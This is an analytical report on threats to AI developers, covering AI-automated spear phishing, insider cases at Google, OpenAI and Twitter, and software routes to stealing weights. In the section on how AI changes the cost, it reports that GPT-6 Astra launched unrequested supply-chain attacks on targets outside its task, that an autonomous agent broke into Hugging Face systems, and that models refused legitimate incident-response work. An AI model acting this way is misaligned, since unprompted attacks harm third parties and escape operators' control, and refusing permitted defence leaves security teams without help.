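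Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, but there may have been more because it cannot see every mailbox. It concluded that the group was interested in US policymaking as well as in stealing technology. A policy expert's mailbox might contain draft regulations or private exchanges with AI companies, though it would not contain model weights. It would also contain genuine correspondence that an attacker could imitate in the next email, perhaps to someone at an AI developer.

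Other groups use similar invitations. The Hacker News' *Chinese TA415 Uses VS Code Remote Tunnels* (2025) reports that another China-aligned group invited US economic policy experts to a supposed closed-door briefing in the summer of 2025. The invitation linked to a password-protected archive containing malware. The law firm Paul Hastings describes North Korean hackers who posed as reporters seeking comment, and Iranian hackers who sometimes invented several people for the same conversation. The extra people may make the first one seem genuine.

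### Deception of a supplier's staff

A company can also lose data because somebody deceives an employee of one of its suppliers. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how customers used the website for its API, which lets other companies connect their software to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that hackers used such a message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems.

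The intruder exported data about OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers among the data that may have been in the export. The intruder did not get chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. In December OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, some of whom had only written to its help centre.

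OpenAI's own staff could not have stopped the text message, and their logins were not involved. But the company could have limited the information Mixpanel collected, since measuring visits to a website does not normally require visitors' names. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after Mixpanel became aware of the intrusion. It stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

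This case involved deceiving a person, but it was minor for an AI company because the intruder took no weights or research and gained no internal access. The stolen data would mainly be useful for further deception. OpenAI warned customers to expect credible phishing messages, and an email that quotes someone's real account identifier is more convincing than one that only uses their name.

### What AI has changed

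Attackers used to need time to research each target and write a suitable message. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company's blog, they therefore mostly saved tailored emails for people such as finance directors and system administrators, and sent everyone else a generic message about a full mailbox.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could automate spear phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They first released the experiment in December 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the results describe the models of that time. Their tool searched for public information about each of 101 recruited participants, then wrote and sent a personal email. In the control group, 12 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 54 per cent for emails by human experts,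 54 per cent for emails by AI alone and 56 per cent for emails by AI with human help. The tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88 per cent of cases.

The large gap between the control group and the others is more informative than the tie between humans and AI. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a rate of 54 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts without the study showing it. The participants also only had to click, whereas an attacker usually needs the target to enter a password or open a file as well.

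For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), a much larger field experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues searched for information about people using only their email addresses, then had a language model write messages based on what they found. Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) reports a sample of 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig. Personalised messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle.

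This supports the earlier study's finding that personalisation works, and the evidence comes from staff at a real employer, though it is not an exact replication. The price may matter even more. At three cents a message, writing to all 3,000 employees of a company would cost $90, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker (OC1). The amateur would still have to build the system and get the emails past the filters.

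AI also makes false messages harder to recognise. In a user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. Seven of the ten emails they rated most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten they rated least suspicious. These ratings do not show how many people would have acted on the emails.

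Criminals already send tailored messages in large numbers. In September, Microsoft (2026) described more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked their accounts departments for nearly $50,000. Microsoft saw several signs that the senders had used generative AI to prepare the email templates. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI judged that its models had given the group that targeted its staff no capabilities beyond what public resources offered.

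AI systems can also continue the conversation after the first email. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation finding is harder to dismiss because people gave up money rather than just reporting a change of opinion.

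Neither task is much like getting a secret from an employee. A person loses nothing by changing her mind in a debate, and most people approve of giving to a good cause. But an employee who reveals a training method may lose her job or go to prison. She can also end the conversation, ask a colleague or check who is writing. The results are therefore weak evidence that an AI could talk a loyal engineer into espionage.

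The results of the donation experiment may be more relevant to elicitation and phishing, where the employee does not realise that she is guarding anything. TA419's targets only had to find an invitation interesting enough to answer, without agreeing to betray anyone. An AI that keeps up friendly, knowledgeable exchanges with hundreds of people could get more of them to answer, although the experiment cannot show how many would then hand over their login.

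### The odds across several targets

An attacker who writes to ten employees needs to deceive only one of them. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of being deceived, independently of the others. The chance that all ten resist is then 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the attacker has about a 65 per cent chance of deceiving at least one.

The 10 per cent figure is an assumption, but it is within the range found in earlier research. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites studies in which roughly 9 to 20 per cent of people fell for phishing in controlled simulations. The table gives the attacker's chance of deceiving at least one person under other assumptions.

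| Chance of deceiving each target | 3 targets | 10 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Halving each employee's chance of error from 10 to 5 per cent lowers an attacker's chance of deceiving at least one of ten targets from 65 to 40 per cent. If the attacker then writes to 50 people, that chance rises to 92 per cent. Personalised messages that are easy to produce in large numbers therefore help the attacker even if each one is no better than a human expert's, and training that makes staff somewhat more careful cannot make up for this on its own.

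In practice, what one employee does can affect whether others are deceived. If one of the first three recipients reports the email and the company blocks it before the other seven see it, the attacker's chance of success falls to 27 per cent. Attackers can reduce this risk by writing to people at different organisations who rarely talk to each other. Engler's enquiries show that a warning can still spread through a professional community.

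Deceiving one employee does not always lead to a serious loss. Her password may be useless without a hardware key, or her account may not give access to anything valuable. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of Czybik's team work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to more rigorously apply measures that limit the damage.

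## Recorded insider cases at AI and technology companies

Few cases of insiders taking secrets from technology companies have reached court, and even fewer concern AI. In the best documented one, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages about the data centres where the company trains its models.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets its data centres run machine learning efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the data centres and the software that connects them. According to the original indictment, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google let only employees whose work concerned these documents read them. The restriction did not exclude Ding, who was one of those employees.

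Ding's outside ties began with an ordinary job search. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China in August 2020, and that the recruiter later introduced him to six Chinese companies. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and prosecutors date the first theft to the same month. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. In 2023 he left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups. He did not tell Google about any of this.

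One exchange comes close to the elicitation that intelligence services practise. In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library, and whether he would tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that confidentiality covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job. Yuan was asking for what Ding knew rather than for files, and may have thought the request normal.

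Ding uploaded the files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The 2024 indictment cited more than 500 files, and the Department of Justice raised this to more than 1,000 when it expanded the charges in February 2025. The Wire China puts the total at over 14,000 pages, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets. These pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Ding took know-how for building the machines that produce model weights, but not the weights themselves.

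It is unclear how much the files would have helped a competitor. Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent them to anybody, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild the system from them. *Bloomberg Government's Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent (2026)* quotes his lawyer telling the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. But Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He also downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

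Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's uploads. Its monitoring software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, and a member of its security team testified that Ding's way of copying text had removed the labels that the software relied on. In early December 2023 Google noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. The investigator closed the case after Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material.

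Ding took that call at one in the morning in China. He had given his badge to an intern in California, who swiped it so that Ding would seem to be at the office. His laptop's IP address should have shown Google where he was, but the company didn't notice that it conflicted with his badge record.

An outside tip exposed Ding in late December, when somebody told Google that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

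A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order, in which the judge found too little evidence of such knowledge or intent between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding's talks with Chinese state bodies and his application to a government talent programme came in late 2023, months after most of the copying.

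The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts and that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related firms. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment describes an agreement that gave a company affiliated with MiraclePlus seven per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

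At sentencing, Chhabria described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that twelve days earlier he had found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the earlier description is fair, Google's defences failed for more than a year to detect a thief who had no professional help.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

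Alfozan, a Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He had no permission to attend the meetings in the executive conference room where the company found a recording device, according to the complaint as summarised in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. Prosecutors say he used his staff login and an internal AI tool to look up rooms and meetings.

Prosecutors describe several ties between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia. The royal with whom he exchanged WhatsApp messages told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan agreed. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the filing does not say whether the royal told him to record anything. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says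 he was also in contact with the Saudi communications minister, who attended a round table Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. According to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026), prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the United States the day after his arrest.

These contacts could mean that he was collecting information for the Saudi government. They could also mean that he was a prominent Saudi engineer looking for his next job, since a government that wanted to hire him would also have flattered him and introduced him to ministers. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

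Investigators found 540 recordings on one of his devices, and dozens of them were of meetings at OpenAI. The recordings on his laptop ran to more than 160 hours, and at least one was of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports further claims by prosecutors that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, had AI transcribe them, and kept photographs of a confidential partnership document on his phone. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Both accounts can be true, since someone can learn a great deal from listening to executives without accessing any of that material.

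Staff found the device on 30 September, during what Antena 3 calls a routine check. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking at the place where the device had been. That day, security staff found a second recorder, along with his wallet and identity card, in a bag he had left in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. The first device had been in place for about two days when staff found it, but prosecutors say he recorded meetings over three weeks in September, which would mean that earlier recordings went unnoticed.

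The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody on 19 October as a flight risk, noting among other things that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his bail. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor. He remarked that the case before him at that point involved "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

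At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer may have such material for his work, and possession alone would not show theft. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that the defence will ask for a delay.

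### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

Abouammo's case shows a foreign state paying an employee of an American technology company, though it had nothing to do with AI. He managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East and could look up the private details behind user accounts. Saudi officials wanted to know who was criticising the royal family anonymously.

Abouammo's recruitment was quick, according to the Justice Department's account of the trial. In December 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it. He then began looking up accounts that interested the official. The official paid $200,000 in two instalments into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo left Twitter in 2015, but FBI agents did not question him until 2018. He gave them a false invoice to explain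 one of the payments.

A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other offences, and his original sentence was three and a half years. A second Twitter employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, never stood trial. According to AFP, he left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. Prosecutors cited Alzabarah's departure in arguing that Alfozan should stay in custody.

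### xAI's claims against a departing engineer

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. The company claimed that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before resigning in July. xAI said that it later found the copying in its security logs and that Li admitted it in a meeting. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

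The outside tie in this case is a rival employer. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to amend it. The claims against Li come from one side of a civil dispute between two companies whose founders are in open conflict. If they are true, he resembles Ding more than Abouammo, because he took files to improve his own position.

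### North Korean workers under false identities

North Korea gets its own people hired instead of recruiting existing employees. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities, and accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops so that the workers appear to live there. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that one scheme had placed such workers at more than 100 American companies. In another scheme, which earned over $17 million, Christina Chapman of Arizona helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

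These schemes mainly earn wages for the North Korean state, but a worker with a company login can also take data. Prosecutors say that in early 2024 someone in the scheme made public in June 2025 accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including technical data subject to US arms-export rules. This is the clearest public case involving a company that builds AI, though the contractor is not a frontier developer.

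The security-training company KnowBe4 described another case in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's monitoring staff disconnected it the same evening. The company said it lost no data. Its checks had failed because the engineer used another person's real identity.

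Anthropic has said that people with false identities have tried to get jobs there, but not that any of them succeeded or were North Korean. No public case therefore confirms that a frontier AI developer has employed such a worker.

### Sorting the cases

| Type | Case | Basis | Did a foreign state's officials build a relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | Abouammo, Twitter | Jury verdict | Yes, with a meeting, a gift and payments |
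| Placed | Worker at KnowBe4 | Company's own account | Not needed |
| Placed | Worker at the defence contractor | Prosecutors' account | Not needed |
| Self-motivated | Ding, Google | Jury verdict on trade secrets; espionage counts overturned, appeal pending | Not shown; a private recruiter and a start-up courted him |
| Unproven | Alfozan, OpenAI | Recording charge; not-guilty plea | Contacts alleged, but no request for secrets shown |
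| Unproven | Alzabarah, Twitter | Charges without a trial | Alleged |
| Unproven | Li, xAI | Civil claims; self-motivated if true | Not alleged |

Abouammo's case is the only one in which prosecutors proved in court that a foreign state had recruited an employee, and he worked for a social network. None of the AI cases shows the patient cultivation described in the CIA's recruitment cycle. Ding's recruiter kept in touch with him for nearly two years, but headhunters also do this. The cases of Ding and Li fit the pattern among historical American spies, most of whom volunteered.

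Court records can show in detail how a handler cultivates a recruit. The Department of Justice describes how a US Navy sailor convicted of spying for China came to call his handler "Big Brother Andy". At the handler's request, he used encrypted apps, deleted messages and accepted a new phone and computer. The lack of a similar record from an AI company is therefore evidence, though only weak evidence, that no such cultivation has happened there, because a recruited insider has to fail in several ways before his case reaches court.

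Before an insider can be prosecuted, his employer usually has to notice what he is doing. Google logged Ding's uploads for over a year and closed its first inquiry in reliance on his signature. If the outside tip had come ten days later, he would probably have been in Beijing, and there might have been no trial. The authorities also have to reach the suspect before he leaves, which they failed to do with Alzabarah. Prosecutors then choose charges they can prove. The recording charge against Alfozan may cover everything he did or only the part that was easiest to prove, and outsiders cannot tell which from the charge alone. Even after a jury found Ding guilty of espionage, the judge set that verdict aside on review.

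A company that discovers a leak may also prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, since a trial would alarm investors and could expose more of its secrets. Cases also take years. Ding began copying in May 2022 and the jury convicted him in January 2026, so a recruitment that began in 2025 might not reach court before 2029.

If each recruited insider had a one-in-ten chance of ending up in a public court case, independently of the others, and AI companies had five such insiders, the chance of seeing no case would be 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. With 20 insiders, it would be 12 per cent. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but under it the lack of public cases is fair evidence against dozens of recruited insiders and almost no evidence against a handful.

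Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, has put the likelihood of infiltration at 90 per cent. His time at the company makes his opinion worth hearing, but no public case confirms it. Court records cannot rule it out either, because they would probably look the same if there were one or two well-run agents.

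## What technical compromise can achieve without staff

An outsider who gets in through a software flaw does not need to win anyone's trust, and no employee can turn him down or report him. But he starts without a login and has to find what he wants without an insider's help.

### Four ways in

Software makers regularly find flaws in their products and issue patches, but a patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Attackers need little skill to find unpatched software, because ready-made toolkits check large numbers of systems for known flaws. They mainly need a victim who is slow to update, and many are. According to RAND, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware used flaws from 2010–2012 to attack companies between 2015 and 2018, and reportedly earned $5.9 million.

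A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An attacker can look for one, which takes expertise and time, or buy one for $10,000 to $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up the budget of the lone professional in RAND's classification of attackers (OC2). A crime syndicate with $1 million (OC3) could not afford the most expensive, while a standard state operation with $10 million (OC4) could buy four.

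These prices overstate what an attack costs a state, because its hackers can use the same flaw against many targets. An earlier RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outsider detecting it. China also requires people who find flaws to tell the government before they tell the maker.

Misconfiguration means the software works as designed but somebody has set it up wrongly, for example by leaving a database open without a password. In 2017 attackers broke into nearly 23,000 databases with this fault and held their contents to ransom. Attackers need almost no skill to get in once they find such a mistake, but they can't cause one, so they have to keep searching until a company makes one.

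Programmers build software largely from packages that other people have written. If an attacker poisons a popular package with malicious code, every company that installs it runs that code. In one case, attackers replaced a component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a toolkit that many AI developers use, and took sensitive data from the computers that installed it. An attacker with a specific target needs control over a package that the target uses, and then has to pick out the target from everyone else who installed it. RAND considers AI companies particularly exposed because they develop quickly and rely on many unaudited components.

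RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* rates from 1 to 5 how likely each of these methods is to succeed in a single operation. The table gives the probabilities that these ratings stand for.

| Way in | Amateur (OC1) | Lone professional (OC2) | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
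| Individual zero-day | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Misconfiguration | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Poisoned component | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |

Money helps attackers most with zero-days and poisoned components. It helps least with misconfiguration, probably because even the richest attacker depends on the victim having made a mistake. Patching quickly would therefore take away an amateur's best option but do much less to stop a state.

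RAND estimated these odds for an attack on an average technology company with only basic defences (SL1), and a frontier developer should be harder to attack. It also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if he still needed other methods to reach them.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, and each score is a rough centre of their opinions, not a measured rate. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned components. The last row of the table is therefore less certain than the others.

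A company also faces more than one attacker. If ten amateurs each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a useful misconfiguration, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. In reality their chances are closely linked, because an exposed database is open to all ten, and if the company has no such database, all ten fail.

### From the first computer to the weights

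An intruder's first foothold is usually a machine that holds nothing he wants, such as a test server or an office laptop. To take weights he still has to:

1. find out where the company stores them;
2. gain the permissions of somebody who can read them, often by collecting passwords or keys from the machines he already controls;
3. copy the file to a computer outside the company;
4. avoid attention until he has finished.

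The more carefully an attacker hides the copying, the longer it takes. At 10 megabits per second, which could pass for somebody's video calls, copying one terabyte takes about nine days. At a gigabit per second it takes just over two hours, but a company that monitors its outgoing traffic should notice a transfer that fast.

Even if a company guards its main store well, an attacker may find a copy of the model that is easier to steal. Companies keep backups, researchers make working copies, and training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved versions of a partly trained model that a company can lose track of. RAND puts the chance of exploiting a poorly guarded copy of sensitive data at 40–60 per cent for a syndicate and over 80 per cent for either class of state operation.

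Special hardware could make the second step much harder. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing, which keeps weights and code inside protected hardware while a model runs, came fourth, and a purpose-built, tamper-resistant module for weights came eighth. With such hardware, control of the surrounding server should not be enough to read the weights. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that would profit from its recommendations, though RAND had independent reviewers check for this.

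Stealing insights takes far less of this work, because an engineer's laptop may already have access to the code, documents, messages and experimental systems that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say contain them. At the same 10 megabits per second, a 10-megabyte folder of research notes takes eight seconds to copy. An intruder could also read a training recipe off the screen without copying anything.

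The breach of LastPass, a password-storage company, began on one employee's personal computer. According to RAND, the attackers exploited a flaw in a media program, although a patch had been available for more than two years. They installed software that recorded the employee's keystrokes, then used the captured password to get into sensitive company material. The employee did not have to answer a message or believe a false story. A researcher at an AI organisation who runs an outdated program on a home computer could expose its methods just as easily.

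### Recorded breaches of AI organisations

Public accounts of break-ins at AI organisations often omit how the intruder first got in, so they are better evidence of what companies have lost than of the attackers' methods.

| Organisation and date | Known cause | What the intruder reached, or the company exposed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not publicly established | Details about the design of the company's AI technologies, from staff discussions |
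| Microsoft, 2023 | An access token that opened more storage than intended | 38 terabytes, including backups of staff computers, passwords and over 30,000 internal messages |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Intrusion by Hacktron's researchers through staff accounts | Some internal systems |
| Fireworks AI, 6 October 2026 | Misuse of internal credentials; how the attacker got them is unknown | Customers' secrets, billing details, datasets and incomplete model weights |
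| Fireworks AI, 24 October 2026 | A breach at a cloud provider | Development machines and more customer data |
| Cursor, October 2026 | A key it had given to Fireworks, then credentials stored in its own records | A tampered extension in its marketplace |

The Microsoft case was an exposure, and it does not show that anyone hostile copied the data. The table omits the Mixpanel breach because that breach began with someone deceiving an employee. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the model-sharing platform's infrastructure in July and reached some internal datasets and credentials.

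Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, so an intruder there can reach many companies. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes incidents that Uber and Notion each linked to Fireworks. Uber said an attacker used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and Uber's alerts never fired. Notion said the exposed data included transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. Nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all the incidents.

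At Cursor, which makes a programming tool, the breach became a software supply-chain attack. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from its coding agents. Those records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Cursor's marketplace cache served the tampered extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Programmers install such extensions on the computers where they write code, so a tampered one could give an attacker the kind of laptop access that yields insights.

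Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained its credentials, so the case cannot yet count as either human or technical. Somebody may have stolen them from a badly configured server, or an employee may have typed them into a false login page. The same information is missing for the 2023 OpenAI intrusion. Counting every reported "hack" as technical compromise would overstate how much attackers achieve without involving staff.

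### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025. RAND wrote of one or arguably two irretrievable losses, referring to the leaks of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model reported in January 2024.

The Fireworks breach qualifies this finding. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Intruders therefore reached model weights, but these belonged to unfinished models in customers' accounts, and the public descriptions do not make clear whether the intruders took usable copies. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model's weights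 from its developer.

The Fireworks intruders were probably not looking for weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company blamed a financially motivated group and linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. The victim pays for the usage, which has exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases. A working login is worth more to such criminals than stolen weights, because they would need their own chips to run the model.

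Competitors also have an alternative to theft. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using carefully designed prompts to copy the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but has said that Moonshot did not hack its systems.

The lack of a confirmed theft suggests that amateurs and ordinary criminals have not succeeded, because they often announce what they have stolen or try to sell it. It is much weaker evidence about states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and the developer might not know about the theft.

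### How AI is changing the cost

RAND's scores date from 2024, when finding and exploiting a new flaw still took skilled people a lot of time. AI models can now do more of that work. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the top level of its risk framework (*Path to Astra*).

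The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated attacks hit targets outside the task, and nobody had asked for them.

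The figures therefore combine the model's ability to carry out such an attack with its tendency to start one. An attacker who deliberately asked the model to do so might succeed more often. However, a real company may have monitoring and staff that a simulation lacks, which would make success rarer. Even so, RAND gave a lone professional only a 20–40 per cent chance of success with a poisoned component, and a model that can do much of the work should raise that chance. RAND's scores for amateurs and lone professionals are probably too low by now, although nobody has published new ones.

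Access to the model still limits who benefits. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers the model's full cyber capabilities. Criminals can try to get around this by hijacking the account of a company with wider access, or they can run open models on their own machines.

Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do and to search logs for signs of a break-in. Hugging Face detected and analysed its July intrusion largely with AI. But safety rules that hinder attackers can also hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the incident work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A security team without an alternative ready could lose hours during an attack.

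Attackers have probably gained more from AI than defenders so far, although no one has measured this directly. Gekker and colleagues conclude that organisations' adoption of AI is increasingly outpacing their readiness to secure it, which suggests that defenders are behind. A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker can use the flaw at once. That advantage would shrink if AI also sped up patching, and it should be smallest against companies that get early access to the strongest models.

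## Which threat is larger

Attackers break into companies through software flaws far more often than employees are known to betray their employers. For an AI developer, though, technical compromise is probably the larger threat if the thief wants model weights, and people are if the thief wants algorithmic insights. The evidence comes from breach statistics, expert judgement and a simple calculation, each of which has serious gaps.

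### What breach statistics count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, is one of the broadest yearly counts of security incidents. It uses anonymised records from almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were confirmed breaches, meaning that data reached somebody who had no right to it.

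The table shows the main ways attackers first got in. It leaves out breaches that Verizon attributes to employees' errors or misuse of their access. The last column counts a route as human if it depended on an employee helping or making a mistake at the time.

| How the attacker first got in | Share of breaches | Human or technical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw | 31% | Technical |
| Phishing | 16% | Human |
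| Abused existing login details | 13% | Depends on how the attacker got them |
| Pretexting (a false story, often told by phone) | 6% | Human |

Software flaws were the starting point for 31 per cent of the breaches, and phishing and pretexting together for 22 per cent. Stolen logins could count towards either figure, since some may come from false login pages and others from old leaks. If all of them were obtained by deceiving people, the human share would rise to 35 per cent, above the share for software flaws. About a third of the breaches began in some other way, so it is uncertain which of the two routes is more common.

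Attackers also use stolen logins after they have broken in. Passwork, which sells a password manager, reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches.

The closest figure in Verizon's summary for deception by voice is the one for pretexting, which also includes emails and text messages. In simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40 per cent higher for calls and texts than for emails. For example, if 5 per cent of staff fell for an email, 7 per cent would fall for a call or text. Verizon had data from only 35 such simulations.

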